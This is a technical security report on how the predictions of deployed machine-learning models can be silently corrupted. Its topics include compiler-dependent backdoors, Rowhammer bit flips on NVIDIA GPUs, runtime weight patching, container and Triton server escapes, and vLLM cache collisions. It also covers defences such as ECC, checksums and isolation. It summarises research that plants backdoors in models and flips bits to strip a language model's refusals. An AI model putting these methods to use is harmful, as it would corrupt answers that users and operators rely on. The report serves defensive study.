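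Ordinary testing missed the backdoor. The original and compiled models gave the same label to at least 99.9% of normal test images, so comparing them revealed almost nothing. Four backdoor detectors gave the original models, in which the backdoor was inactive, much the same scores as clean ones. The attack lowered accuracy by up to about three percentage points compared with an untouched model, but a victim who has only the attacker's version can't make that comparison. Testing the compiled model might also miss the backdoor if the compiler or hardware differs from what the attacker targeted. Chen and colleagues tuned one model so that its backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU but did no better than guessing in five other combinations of compiler and hardware.

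Some models may have similar weaknesses that nobody planted. For 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, Chen and colleagues searched for pictures on which the two highest scores were nearly equal, so that a tiny rounding difference could swap them. They then replaced the less important parts of each picture with random values and kept the remainder as a trigger if it still changed the label at least 80% of the time. They found such triggers for 31 models. This is weaker evidence of danger than the planted backdoor, because the triggers were large and the search counted any change of label, so an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer would have less control.

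Retraining the compromised models helped only partly. It cut the attack's success rate on three of them from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, compared with 1% to 10% for clean models. Existing compiler verification tools look for logical errors, and this attack doesn't involve any.

### Anthropic's bugs in 2025

Silent faults can also reach a widely used service by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude language models give worse answers while the service kept running. Only the third was a compiler error.

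| Bug | Models affected | Began | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Unlikely words given high probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler error in choosing words | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4–12 September |

The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long documents. At first, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so the bug affected some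 users much more than others. Anthropic didn't publish the share of requests affected by the other two bugs.

The second bug came from a misconfigured server and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.

The third bug came from mixing two levels of numerical precision. To choose each word, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. Anthropic's models calculate these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips, converts some steps to 32 bits because the chips run them faster that way. If two words have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, the 16-bit format stores both as about 0.4004, and only the 32-bit steps preserve the difference. Different steps could therefore produce different results for which word was most likely, and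 that word was sometimes dropped from the candidates.

Anthropic had worked around this mismatch in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed it and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most likely words. The method was supposed to be inexact only about the least likely of those, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

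Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first complaints from normal feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its standard tests didn't detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. The compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had identified the root causes.

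### When a correctness bug is a vulnerability

All of these faults break prediction integrity when they change an answer, but many are useless to an attacker. A correctness bug becomes a vulnerability if an attacker can choose when it occurs. The scikit-learn precision bug that Stevens and colleagues found can be a vulnerability, since their attacker supplies some of the inputs. The compiler backdoor certainly is one, because the attacker chooses which wrong label the model outputs and when to show the trigger. The compiler is still working as designed, so its developers have no obvious bug to patch.

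Anthropic's compiler bug was serious, but it would have been hard to use in an attack. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, depending on what else the server was doing, and an outsider had little control over that.

CVE-2025-46148 is harder to judge. Someone who knew which inputs produced wrong distances might be able to submit a photograph that caused a false match, but MITRE's description does not show that this is possible. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation. Its severity score lists no impact on integrity, which is odd for a flaw whose only stated effect is an incorrect result.

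A bug can also become a vulnerability once someone works out what triggers it. Public bug reports often include this information because developers need an example to reproduce the problem.

### Comparing implementations

The main defence is to run the same model and input through two implementations and investigate any disagreement. Developers can compare eager mode with compiled mode, one compiler with another, or a GPU with a CPU.

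Testers have to decide how large a difference between outputs to tolerate. FUEL's rule would allow a gap of about 0.004 between the two computed values of the square root of 10, which is more than 17,000 times the actual difference. A much stricter rule would flag harmless rounding. But a loose rule can miss a changed prediction when a model's top two scores are almost tied, so it makes sense to compare the final labels as well as the scores.

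A disagreement between two implementations doesn't show which one is wrong, as CVE-2025-46148 illustrates, and two that share a faulty routine will give the same wrong answer. The comparison also covers only the inputs that someone tries. Analysing source code without running it can fill some of this gap. In *Rise From The Ashes*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used language models to check whether the layers of PyTorch's code made consistent assumptions about the data they exchanged. They found 31 bugs, 30 of which the fuzzers used for comparison had missed. Maintainers confirmed 26.

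Running a second implementation at least doubles the computing needed for each request checked, so an operator of a large service would probably check only a sample. A small sample can miss a rare bug. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests, a random sample of 100 has about a 45% chance of including no affected requests. Two correct runs of a language model can produce different text, so the operator should compare the probabilities each run assigns to the words.

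Anthropic responded to its bugs with more sensitive tests and plans to run quality checks continuously on its live systems. It also replaced the approximate method of finding likely words with an exact one and did more of the arithmetic in 32 bits, accepting a slight loss of efficiency. Chen and colleagues found that more precise arithmetic also makes the compiler backdoor less reliable, as it worked less often with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit or 16-bit ones. However, 64-bit numbers take up twice as much memory as 32-bit ones.

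Checking every live input against the uncompiled model would expose the backdoor as soon as the attacker used it. But it would remove the speedup that was the reason for compiling the model, and the uncompiled version may not run on a phone at all.

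## Bit flips in GPU memory

A stored weight can change even if no program writes to it. Computers and GPUs keep most of their data in DRAM, memory that stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds. The cells are arranged in rows, and reading one row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program reads the same rows often enough between two refreshes, a cell next to them can lose or gain enough charge to flip its bit. This effect is called Rowhammer.

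The attacker only needs permission to read their own memory, as long as some of it is next to the victim's. Rowhammer has become easier as manufacturers have packed memory cells closer together. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites about 139,000 reads of a row to flip a bit in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Many memory chips now track which rows programs read most and refresh the neighbouring rows early. Attackers get around this by also reading decoy rows, so that the tracker misses the rows that cause the flips.

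### Why one bit can be enough

The damage from a flip depends on which bit it hits. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the fraction, which supplies the digits. The table shows how single flips change a weight of 0.5.

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
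| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

Most weights in a trained network are between −2 and 2, and every FP16 weight in that range has a 0 as its highest exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies a weight of 0.01 by 65,536. The result, about 655, makes that weight's contribution much larger than everything the network adds to it. If the weight's magnitude is between 1 and 2, the flip produces infinity or NaN.

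In the toy classifier, flipping the highest exponent bit changes the first weight from 2 to 0, the second from −1 to minus infinity, or the bias from −0.5 to −32,768. Any one of these changes switches the answer for (1, 1) from "yes" to "no". Flipping the lowest fraction bit of the first weight changes it from 2 to 2.002, and the answer stays "yes".

The 32-bit format has eight exponent bits, and flipping the highest one turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. This error is far larger than in the 16-bit format, but only one bit in 32 can cause it, compared with one in 16. Developers often compress models by storing weights as 8-bit integers, which limits the damage because a single flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps on a scale of 256 possible values.

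### GPUHammer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete GPU, one with its own memory. The researchers used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They hammered four of its memory banks and found only eight bits that flipped. Six went from 0 to 1, the direction that enlarges small weights.

The team then tested four of those bits on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. They made 50 attempts for each classifier and flip, shifting the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight. Each set of 50 took about half an hour. Two of the four flips hit the highest exponent bit and two hit fraction bits. The table gives the lowest ImageNet accuracy from the 50 attempts for one flip of each kind.

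| Model | No flip | Highest exponent bit | Fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, so one flip made all five models useless. With one of the exponent flips, the models lost an average of 20% of their original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. The same attack did little damage to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the available flips fell on the highest exponent bit. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find one that did.

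An earlier study, *Terminal Brain Damage* by Hong and colleagues, simulated such flips and estimated that almost half of a network's weights contain a bit whose flip reduces accuracy by more than 10%. Researchers can flip any bit in a simulation, but the attacker on the A6000 could flip only eight, at fixed places in the memory, and had to move the model until a useful weight lay on top of one. If half of all weights are vulnerable, two random attempts have a 75% chance of hitting at least one. The average accuracy loss of only 20% after two attempts is still consistent with this, since Hong's threshold was low and flips in many vulnerable weights probably reduce accuracy by far less than 100%.

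The attack assumes that the attacker and the victim take turns using one GPU, that the attacker can run programs on it with ordinary user rights, and that error-correcting memory is off. It also assumes that the victim's software manages memory with a tool that immediately reuses memory that another program has just released, which lets the attacker influence where the model is stored. NVIDIA offers a setting that divides a GPU's memory between customers, and another that assigns whole GPUs to one customer's confidential virtual machine. According to Lin and colleagues, both would block this attack because they keep different customers' data out of the same memory bank.

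### Backdoors and language models

GPUHammer degraded predictions. To plant a backdoor instead, an attacker has to change particular weights without affecting ordinary answers. A single flip can be enough if it hits the right weight. Suppose the toy classifier has a third input that is 0 in normal use, with a weight of −0.00015, which is too small to make a practical difference. Flipping the weight's highest exponent bit multiplies it by 65,536, to about −10, and creates the backdoor described at the start of the report.

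*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) reports that one flip can likewise plant a backdoor in a full-size neural network. The attacker has to know the model's weights to work out which bit to flip. Lin and colleagues note that earlier researchers had planted backdoors by flipping bits in a computer's ordinary memory. They expected that attacks needing several flips could be adapted to GPUs.

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson and colleagues, 2024) showed that flipping 5 to 25 chosen bits can make a language model answer harmful requests that it normally refuses. Because the flips change the model itself, the user's request needs no special wording. Most of this work used simulated flips, but the team also carried out the attack with Rowhammer on a real GPU. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists such jailbreaks among the few results that attackers had achieved with GPU bit flips by then.

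Simulations show which bits would be worth flipping, but not whether a particular card has weak cells in the right places. Matching 25 weights to 25 weak cells is much harder than matching one. An attacker who could write freely to GPU memory wouldn't need weak cells.

### From one flip to the whole machine

Three papers in 2026 showed how to turn a flip into that kind of access. A GPU keeps page tables, which record the parts of physical memory that each program may use, in the same memory as everyone's data. The attacker places one of their own page tables on a weak cell and flips a bit in it. The altered entry then points to another page table, which the attacker can edit to gain access to any part of the GPU's memory.

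The GPUBreach team used this method to read and write all of an A6000's memory. They then took full control of the computer by exploiting errors in NVIDIA's driver, the software the computer uses to control the GPU. The attack worked even though the IOMMU, a hardware barrier that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach, was on. The team repeated the computer takeover with two other GPUs, but simulated the bit flips because they had seen none on those GPUs.

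Hu and colleagues gained access to all GPU memory and all of the computer's main memory in an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, not counting the time they had already spent searching the card for usable weak cells. Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, also found bit flips on the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports 1,171 flips for that card and states that the demonstration ended with full control of the host computer. Both attacks required the IOMMU to be off, which Schneier on Security describes as the default.

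All three attacks therefore gave the attacker much wider privileges than GPUHammer, which could only damage whichever weight happened to be on a weak cell. Full write access to GPU memory would let an attacker change the exact weights needed for a backdoor or a targeted misprediction.

Hu and colleagues also found flips on 16 of the 17 A6000 cards they tested, but on none of the eight cards from NVIDIA's next generation, Ada. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so an operator who finds few flips on one card can't assume that the next will have as few.

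### Error-correcting memory

The usual defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. These NVIDIA cards appear to store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in such a block flips, the hardware corrects it. If two flip, the hardware detects the error but can't repair it. If three or more flip, the hardware may "correct" the wrong bit, and the program then continues with bad data.

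ECC would have stopped GPUHammer, because the attack's eight flips were all in different rows. ECC reserves 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning tasks. Despite this modest overhead, many operators leave ECC off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies rented out cards with ECC off by default.

In *GPUThor*, some of the same researchers (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC isn't enough. They found a way to read the rows next to the target far more often than the decoy rows, which raised the hammering intensity to nearly 6.6 times that of earlier patterns. The table compares results on the A6000. All the flip counts come from tests with ECC off.

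| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Demonstrated effect | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined accuracy | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of GPU and computer | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of GPU and computer | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of GPU and computer | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | GPU crashes, wider privileges | Yes |

Each team counted flips on its own cards, so small differences in the table mean little. But differences between cards are unlikely to explain why GPUThor's figure is about 150 times GDDRHammer's, because the most vulnerable of the 16 cards in Hu's survey had only 17 times as many flips as the least vulnerable.

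Large numbers of flips defeat ECC because some land in the same block by chance. The worst card that Lin and colleagues tested, an RTX A5000, had about 94,000 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte, which contains about 17 million blocks. If the flips were scattered at random, roughly 270 blocks would have two flips, and the chance of at least one block having three would be about 40%. The team counted 306 double flips and two triple flips. Under the same assumption of randomness, ten times as many flips would produce about 100 times as many doubles and 1,000 times as many triples, so a modest improvement in hammering can weaken ECC considerably.

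These counts also came from tests with ECC off. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one double flip an hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset the card, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud system. After nine uncorrectable errors in one bank, the card reports itself as defective. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* says this would happen within a day. Most double flips therefore threaten the availability of predictions.

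Triple flips are more dangerous for integrity because ECC miscorrected some of them, so corrupted data passed as valid. The team also found that the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to shut down after a double flip was detected, and a program could still use the bad data during that time. They exploited both weaknesses to gain wider privileges with ECC on. A triple flip in a model's weights would cause a silent failure, but triple flips are rare and their positions are hard to choose, so attacking the page tables is probably the more practical way to change a prediction.

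ECC is still worth using because it corrects and counts the great majority of flips. On the A5000, single flips outnumbered double flips by about 300 to one, so a sudden rise in corrected errors could warn an operator of an attack. The warning would be weaker if the attacker already knew where the double flips were and hammered only those rows.

According to TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*, NVIDIA responded in August 2026 by recommending ECC together with isolation. TechRadar reported in September that there was still no patch or CVE number. A patch may not be able to stop the flips themselves, because they come from the physical design of the memory. Software can make them harder to exploit, for example by keeping page tables away from users' data or allocating memory less predictably. To remove the underlying flaw, Lin and colleagues recommend better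 tracking of reads inside the memory chips.

None of these attacks used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is found in the most powerful AI chips and the largest data centres. Lin and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on a server GPU with HBM. The GPUHammer team found no flips on an NVIDIA A100, which has HBM, but warned that the memory's built-in error correction might have hidden some. TecnoAndroid reports that the GPUThor team considers the A100 still exposed in principle. For now, the strongest evidence concerns workstation and desktop cards, which smaller companies and cloud customers use to run models.

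### Faulty chips in training runs

Hardware can also corrupt a model by accident. A processor with a manufacturing defect or a worn part may occasionally calculate a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. ECC memory doesn't catch these errors because it stores the wrong number with check bits that match it.

Large training runs are vulnerable to bit flips because they use thousands of chips for weeks and combine their results. In a common arrangement, each machine calculates a gradient from its own share of the data, and all of them apply the average. Suppose four machines should each calculate a gradient of 0.01 for one weight, but a fault flips the highest exponent bit of one result and turns it into about 655. The average becomes about 164. Every machine then makes the same wrong update, so comparing their copies of the model would not reveal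 the fault.

An error this large would probably disrupt training visibly, and engineers could return to a saved copy of the model, but a small error might pass unnoticed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) attributes six of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training to silent data corruption. That figure can include only corruption that somebody noticed. Google expected such faults to affect training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to its 2023 technical report. Its engineers repeated calculations to find the machines responsible, which works only if a fault-free machine gives exactly the same result each time.

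An accidental fault during training is unlikely to create a useful backdoor, since nobody chose the change. It can still do more lasting harm than a bit flip during inference, because its effects become part of the trained weights.

### Checksums on weights in memory

An operator can compute a checksum of the weights in memory when the model loads, then recompute it at intervals and compare. A suitable checksum detects any single flip, including one that plants a backdoor without affecting ordinary answers. Unlike ECC, it can also detect a triple flip or a weight that an attacker overwrote through altered page tables. The checksum can't repair the damage, but the server can reload the original file.

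The number of answers a flip affects depends on how often the operator checks the weights. If a server handles 100 requests a second and checks its weights every ten minutes, a flip at a random moment would affect an average of 30,000 answers before the next check began. An ordinary processor takes several minutes to check a 100-gigabyte model. The operator could spread out this work by checking a small part of the model after each batch of requests, but that wouldn't shorten the time needed to check all the weights.

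A test that needs less computation is to record the largest weight in each layer and later check for anything larger. This would catch a weight that had jumped from 0.5 to 32,768. It would miss the toy classifier's backdoor if the layer already contained a weight of 10, and it would miss every flip that made a weight smaller.

A checksum detects changes only in the data it covers. Lin and colleagues note that integrity checks can easily detect altered weights, so after gaining control of the GPU's memory, they changed one instruction in a mathematics library instead. The accuracy of five ImageNet models fell to about 0.1%, although their weights were unchanged. An operator could add the GPU's code to the check, but an attacker with that much access might also alter the checking program or its reference value. Keeping both on a separate machine would make this harder, but that machine would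 still rely on the compromised GPU or computer to send it an accurate copy of the memory.

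## Privilege escalation and failed isolation on shared servers

An operating system gives each program privileges, such as permission to read certain files or control certain other programs. On Linux, the root account has nearly all of these privileges, and the administrator account on Windows is similar. Attackers can escalate their privileges by exploiting a flaw in a program that already runs as root.

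An intruder who becomes root on the toy classifier's server can alter the weights in memory, the model file, the threshold, the code or the outgoing answer, and can delete the log entries that would reveal the change. Privilege escalation doesn't change any predictions by itself, so (1, 1) still gets a "yes" if the intruder does nothing else. Banerjee and colleagues list privilege escalation as a threat to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but bit flips as a threat to integrity alone.

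Cloud companies often run each customer's software in a container, which has its own files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on the machine. A program that escapes from its container gains rights on the host, the machine outside it. A single inference server may not separate its users at all, because one program answers everyone's requests. One user may then be able to affect another's answer without gaining any rights on the operating system.

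### Changing a model while it runs

Costales and colleagues measured what an intruder with root or administrator rights could do to a running model. The intruder first obtains a copy of the model, for example from another installation of the same product, and works out the changes on their own computer. They then only have to send a few new weights to the victim's machine and write them over the old ones.

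Retraining the whole model would change every weight, and sending a full set of new weights might alert the victim's network monitoring. The team therefore used masked retraining. They added a trigger to copies of some training examples and gave those copies the wrong label that they wanted the model to predict. They then calculated each weight's gradient on the combined original and altered data, selected weights with large gradients and trained only those.

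The table shows some of the smallest patches that worked. The last two columns give the share of triggered inputs that received the attacker's chosen answer.

| Model | Weights changed | Normal accuracy before | Normal accuracy after | Trigger success before | Trigger success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF detector | 10 of 107,400 | 96.54% | 95.50% | 54.07% | 93.02% |
| Handwritten digits | 200 of 3.3 million | 99.24% | 98.39% | 8.93% | 98.85% |
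| CIFAR-10 images | 1,000 of 45.9 million | 95.01% | 92.15% | 9.89% | 92.79% |
| Steering angle | About 100 of 2.1 million | 98.05% | 98.62% | 33.16% | 99.73% |

The CIFAR-10 patch changed about 0.002% of the weights, or 4 kilobytes of a 184-megabyte model. The choice of weights mattered, since changing random blocks of the same total size in the same layers achieved only 82.48% on triggered images and lowered normal accuracy to 89.00%. The team counted any steering angle within 30 degrees of the target as correct, so the steering result is less impressive than it looks.

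The attacker doesn't need much training data. With 1% of it and larger patches, three of the four models still met the team's standard for an effective attack, and the fourth, the PDF detector, narrowly missed it. The team also evaded STRIP, a defence that blends each input with random images and flags inputs whose predictions vary unusually little. They trained the digit classifier's patch to keep that variation normal, which reduced its success on triggered images from 99.97% to 95.16%.

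Rerunning recorded inputs might still expose the patch. The CIFAR-10 model lost 2.86 percentage points of accuracy, so at least that share of ordinary images received a different label. A random sample of 100 images would have about a 95% chance of including one of them. A larger patch can be harder to detect this way. Changing up to 10,000 weights in every layer of the digit classifier lowered its normal accuracy by only 0.07 points.

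Costales and colleagues agree that making the weights read-only should block the attack, but the server must first write them to memory, and an attacker could alter them before the protection takes effect. An attacker who can run code inside the model's own process could also turn the protection off. The attacker's changes disappear when the server reloads the original file, which may leave investigators little to examine.

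These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on a running large language model. Related work changes the model at a different stage. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes an attacker who can rewrite the model file but has no access to the running system. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports that researchers have been moving from poisoning training data to editing finished weights directly, which needs less data and computing.

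The same paper describes a difficulty for attackers that doesn't arise with image classifiers. A language model with a backdoor may begin its reply to a harmful request with "Yes" and then refuse anyway, so the attacker has to control a whole passage instead of one label. A large model's size alone probably doesn't protect it, since *PrisonBreak* needed at most 25 flipped bits to get past a language model's refusals. An attacker with root access could presumably make the same changes directly.

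### The NVIDIA container escape

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the host's GPUs, and many cloud AI services depend on it. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with root rights. *NVIDIAScape*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) that let this helper inherit settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious container could use those settings to make the helper run the attacker's code, without any memory corruption.

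Wiz demonstrated the attack by running a harmless command as root on the host. Two of its researchers also exploited the toolkit at a public hacking contest in May 2025 and won $30,000, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025). Wiz wrote that a malicious customer could steal or manipulate the models of every other customer on the same hardware, but it did not report changing a model itself. The claim is plausible because Costales and colleagues also assumed root access to the host. However, their method patched weights in the computer's main memory, so changing weights held on a GPU would require a different method.

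CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin, which rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10 and lists data tampering among its possible effects. The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixes it. CISA's July 2025 assessment, included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, recorded no exploitation but rated the technical impact as total.

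Keeping a server off the internet doesn't remove this risk. The attacker needs somebody to run a malicious container, which a developer might download from a public collection. Wiz had already disclosed another escape from the same toolkit in 2024.

### Reaching another customer's request

Research on Replicate, a company that hosts customers' models, came closer to changing another customer's prediction. In *The risk in malicious AI models*, Wiz describes finding a queue of requests that several customers apparently shared. Its researchers expected that anyone who could modify the queue could influence other customers' predictions. Cyber Security News reports that they removed a specific customer request from the queue and altered it.

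A checksum on the weights wouldn't detect this kind of tampering, because the model stays intact while the attacker changes its input or where its output goes. The attacker can also tamper with a single request and leave the others alone.

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025), a conference presentation on Wiz's research, showed that an escape from a container at Replicate could lead to the same queue. The escape gave the researchers access to the host, where they found a password for the queue. The slides list interference with predictions as a potential impact. TechTarget reports that Wiz had found similar problems at Hugging Face and SAP AI Core.

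Isolation can also fail before a model starts running. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to its Vertex AI service. The software used a predictable name for the default storage location and didn't check who owned that location. An attacker could have used their own account to hijack a customer's upload and poison the model, without access to the customer's project. Google has fixed the flaw.

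### The Triton flaws

Triton is NVIDIA's open-source inference server. Its Python backend runs models written in Python and supports several other types. The backend's separate processes communicate through a private region of shared memory. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how a remote user without a login could reach that region.

The attack combined an information leak with a missing check. An error message revealed the name of the backend's private shared memory region. Triton also lets users place their inputs and outputs in shared memory, which avoids copying large amounts of data. The server didn't check whether the region a user named belonged to that user, so an attacker who knew the private region's name could read and write the backend's internal data.

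Wiz explained how this access worked and said the full chain could let an attacker take over the server and manipulate its responses, but it withheld the details of the takeover. An attacker might not need to take over the server to change a prediction, because the backend uses the exposed memory for inference requests. Altering a request or answer in that memory would require careful timing, though, and Wiz didn't report trying it.

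Other researchers did take control of Triton. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day Two Results* (2025) credits Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang with a successful attack that combined four bugs. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025), an advisory for one flaw they reported, states that an attacker could combine it with others to run code as root without logging in. Wiz also attempted to attack Triton but ran out of time, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day One Results* (2025). It is unclear whether Wiz used the same chain. None of these accounts describes a changed prediction.

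The three flaws in Wiz's chain look less serious when scored separately. TechRadar's *Security flaws in key Nvidia enterprise tool could have let hackers run* gives scores of 8.1 for CVE-2025-23319, 7.5 for CVE-2025-23320 and 5.9 for CVE-2025-23334. The first is an out-of-bounds write, and *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists data tampering among its effects. The third is an out-of-bounds read, for which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23334* (2025) lists only information disclosure. An operator who dismissed leaks as irrelevant to integrity could miss a step that makes tampering possible.

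NVIDIA fixed the chain in version 25.07, released in August 2025. A month later, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) described another flaw that let an attacker find and access the Python backend's shared memory, and listed denial of service as its effect. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) announced further Triton vulnerabilities in August 2026.

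### The vLLM cache collision

An attacker may be able to affect another user's answer without breaking out of an isolated environment. When a language model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results called keys and values, which it uses to generate each word of the answer. Many prompts start with the same text, often the operator's system prompt. The vLLM inference server uses prefix caching, which saves the results for that text and reuses them.

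vLLM finds saved results by computing a hash, a short number derived from the text. Two different texts occasionally have the same hash, which is called a collision. The server may then answer one prompt with results calculated from another. Version 3.12 of Python, the programming language that vLLM uses, gave a certain empty value a constant hash, which made vLLM's hashes predictable.

GitHub's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-25183, explains that somebody could cause a hash collision on purpose. An attacker who knew another user's prompt could fill the cache with results from a different prompt that had the same hash. When the other user submitted their prompt, the model would base its prediction partly on the attacker's text. This violates prediction integrity even though the weights are correct and the user's text arrived unchanged.

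The advisory doesn't describe a demonstration of the attack. Finding a colliding text that leads to a chosen wrong answer would probably be much harder than finding one that merely confuses the model. MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 2.6 and rates its effect on integrity as low. That seems reasonable for an ordinary chatbot, but a wrong answer could matter much more if another program acts on it automatically.

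Accidental collisions are extremely rare. GitHub's advisory estimates one in a trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages with an average prompt length of 300. A server that handles 100 requests a second would take more than 300 years to receive a trillion. Version 0.7.2 of vLLM made deliberate collisions harder by starting the hash calculation from a different value each time the server runs. A stronger hash such as SHA-256 would protect better but use more memory and slow the server.

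Research in 2026 has explored other ways to corrupt the same cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that vLLM stores one copy of each shared block with no integrity protection, so a single flipped bit affects every request that uses the block, including later ones. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) distinguishes incorrect responses from incoherent ones, because incoherent ones reveal the fault and defeat the attacker's purpose. Like GPUHammer, the attack needs a GPU that untrusted customers share without hardware partitioning.

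*BlockJack* (2026) targets the records that link each request to its cached results. A fault in these records can make a request read the wrong results even if every stored value is correct. The attacker therefore doesn't have to search the weights or cached values for a bit that makes a difference among a huge number that don't.

### Least privilege and separate machines

Least privilege means giving each program only the rights it needs. An inference server can usually run under an account that can read the model file but can't change it or access other programs' memory. At Replicate, the researchers' container had network rights that helped them find and interfere with the connection to the queue. Removing those rights would probably have blocked that route. But the NVIDIA toolkit needs high privileges to connect a container to a GPU, so a flaw in the toolkit can undo the container's restrictions.

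Wiz warns against relying on containers as the only barrier between customers and recommends adding a stronger one, such as virtualization. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that escapes from a container inside it still has to break out of the virtual machine. Giving each customer a separate physical machine is safer still, because customers don't share hardware, but it costs more, since one customer's idle GPU can't serve another.

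Neither measure separates the users of a single service. One copy of vLLM may answer thousands of people using a company's chatbot. The server can add a secret value called a salt to the hash, so that only requests with the same salt share results. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* notes that vLLM leaves salting off by default and that salting separates organisations or groups of customers, not individual customers. A separate cache for every user would be safer, but the server would have to process the same system prompt again for each one.

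### Confidential computing and physical attacks

Confidential computing is meant to protect a model from whoever controls the host, which an ordinary virtual machine doesn't do. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software can't obtain, and some designs also stop that software from altering the memory. NVIDIA offers a version for GPUs that encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU. With these protections, an attacker with root on the host shouldn't be able to patch the weights as Costales and colleagues did, although an attacker with root inside the virtual machine still could.

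The customer also needs to know that the machine is running the right software. In attestation, the processor takes a checksum-like measurement of the software as it starts and signs the result with a secret key. The customer compares the signed measurement with the expected one before sending any data. If the measurement covers the model file, the customer can also detect a substituted model.

Attestation shows which software the machine loaded but doesn't detect flaws in it. A protected virtual machine running an unpatched copy of Triton would pass attestation if the customer expected that version, and a remote attacker could still exploit Triton. The same is true of a copy of vLLM with the cache collision flaw.

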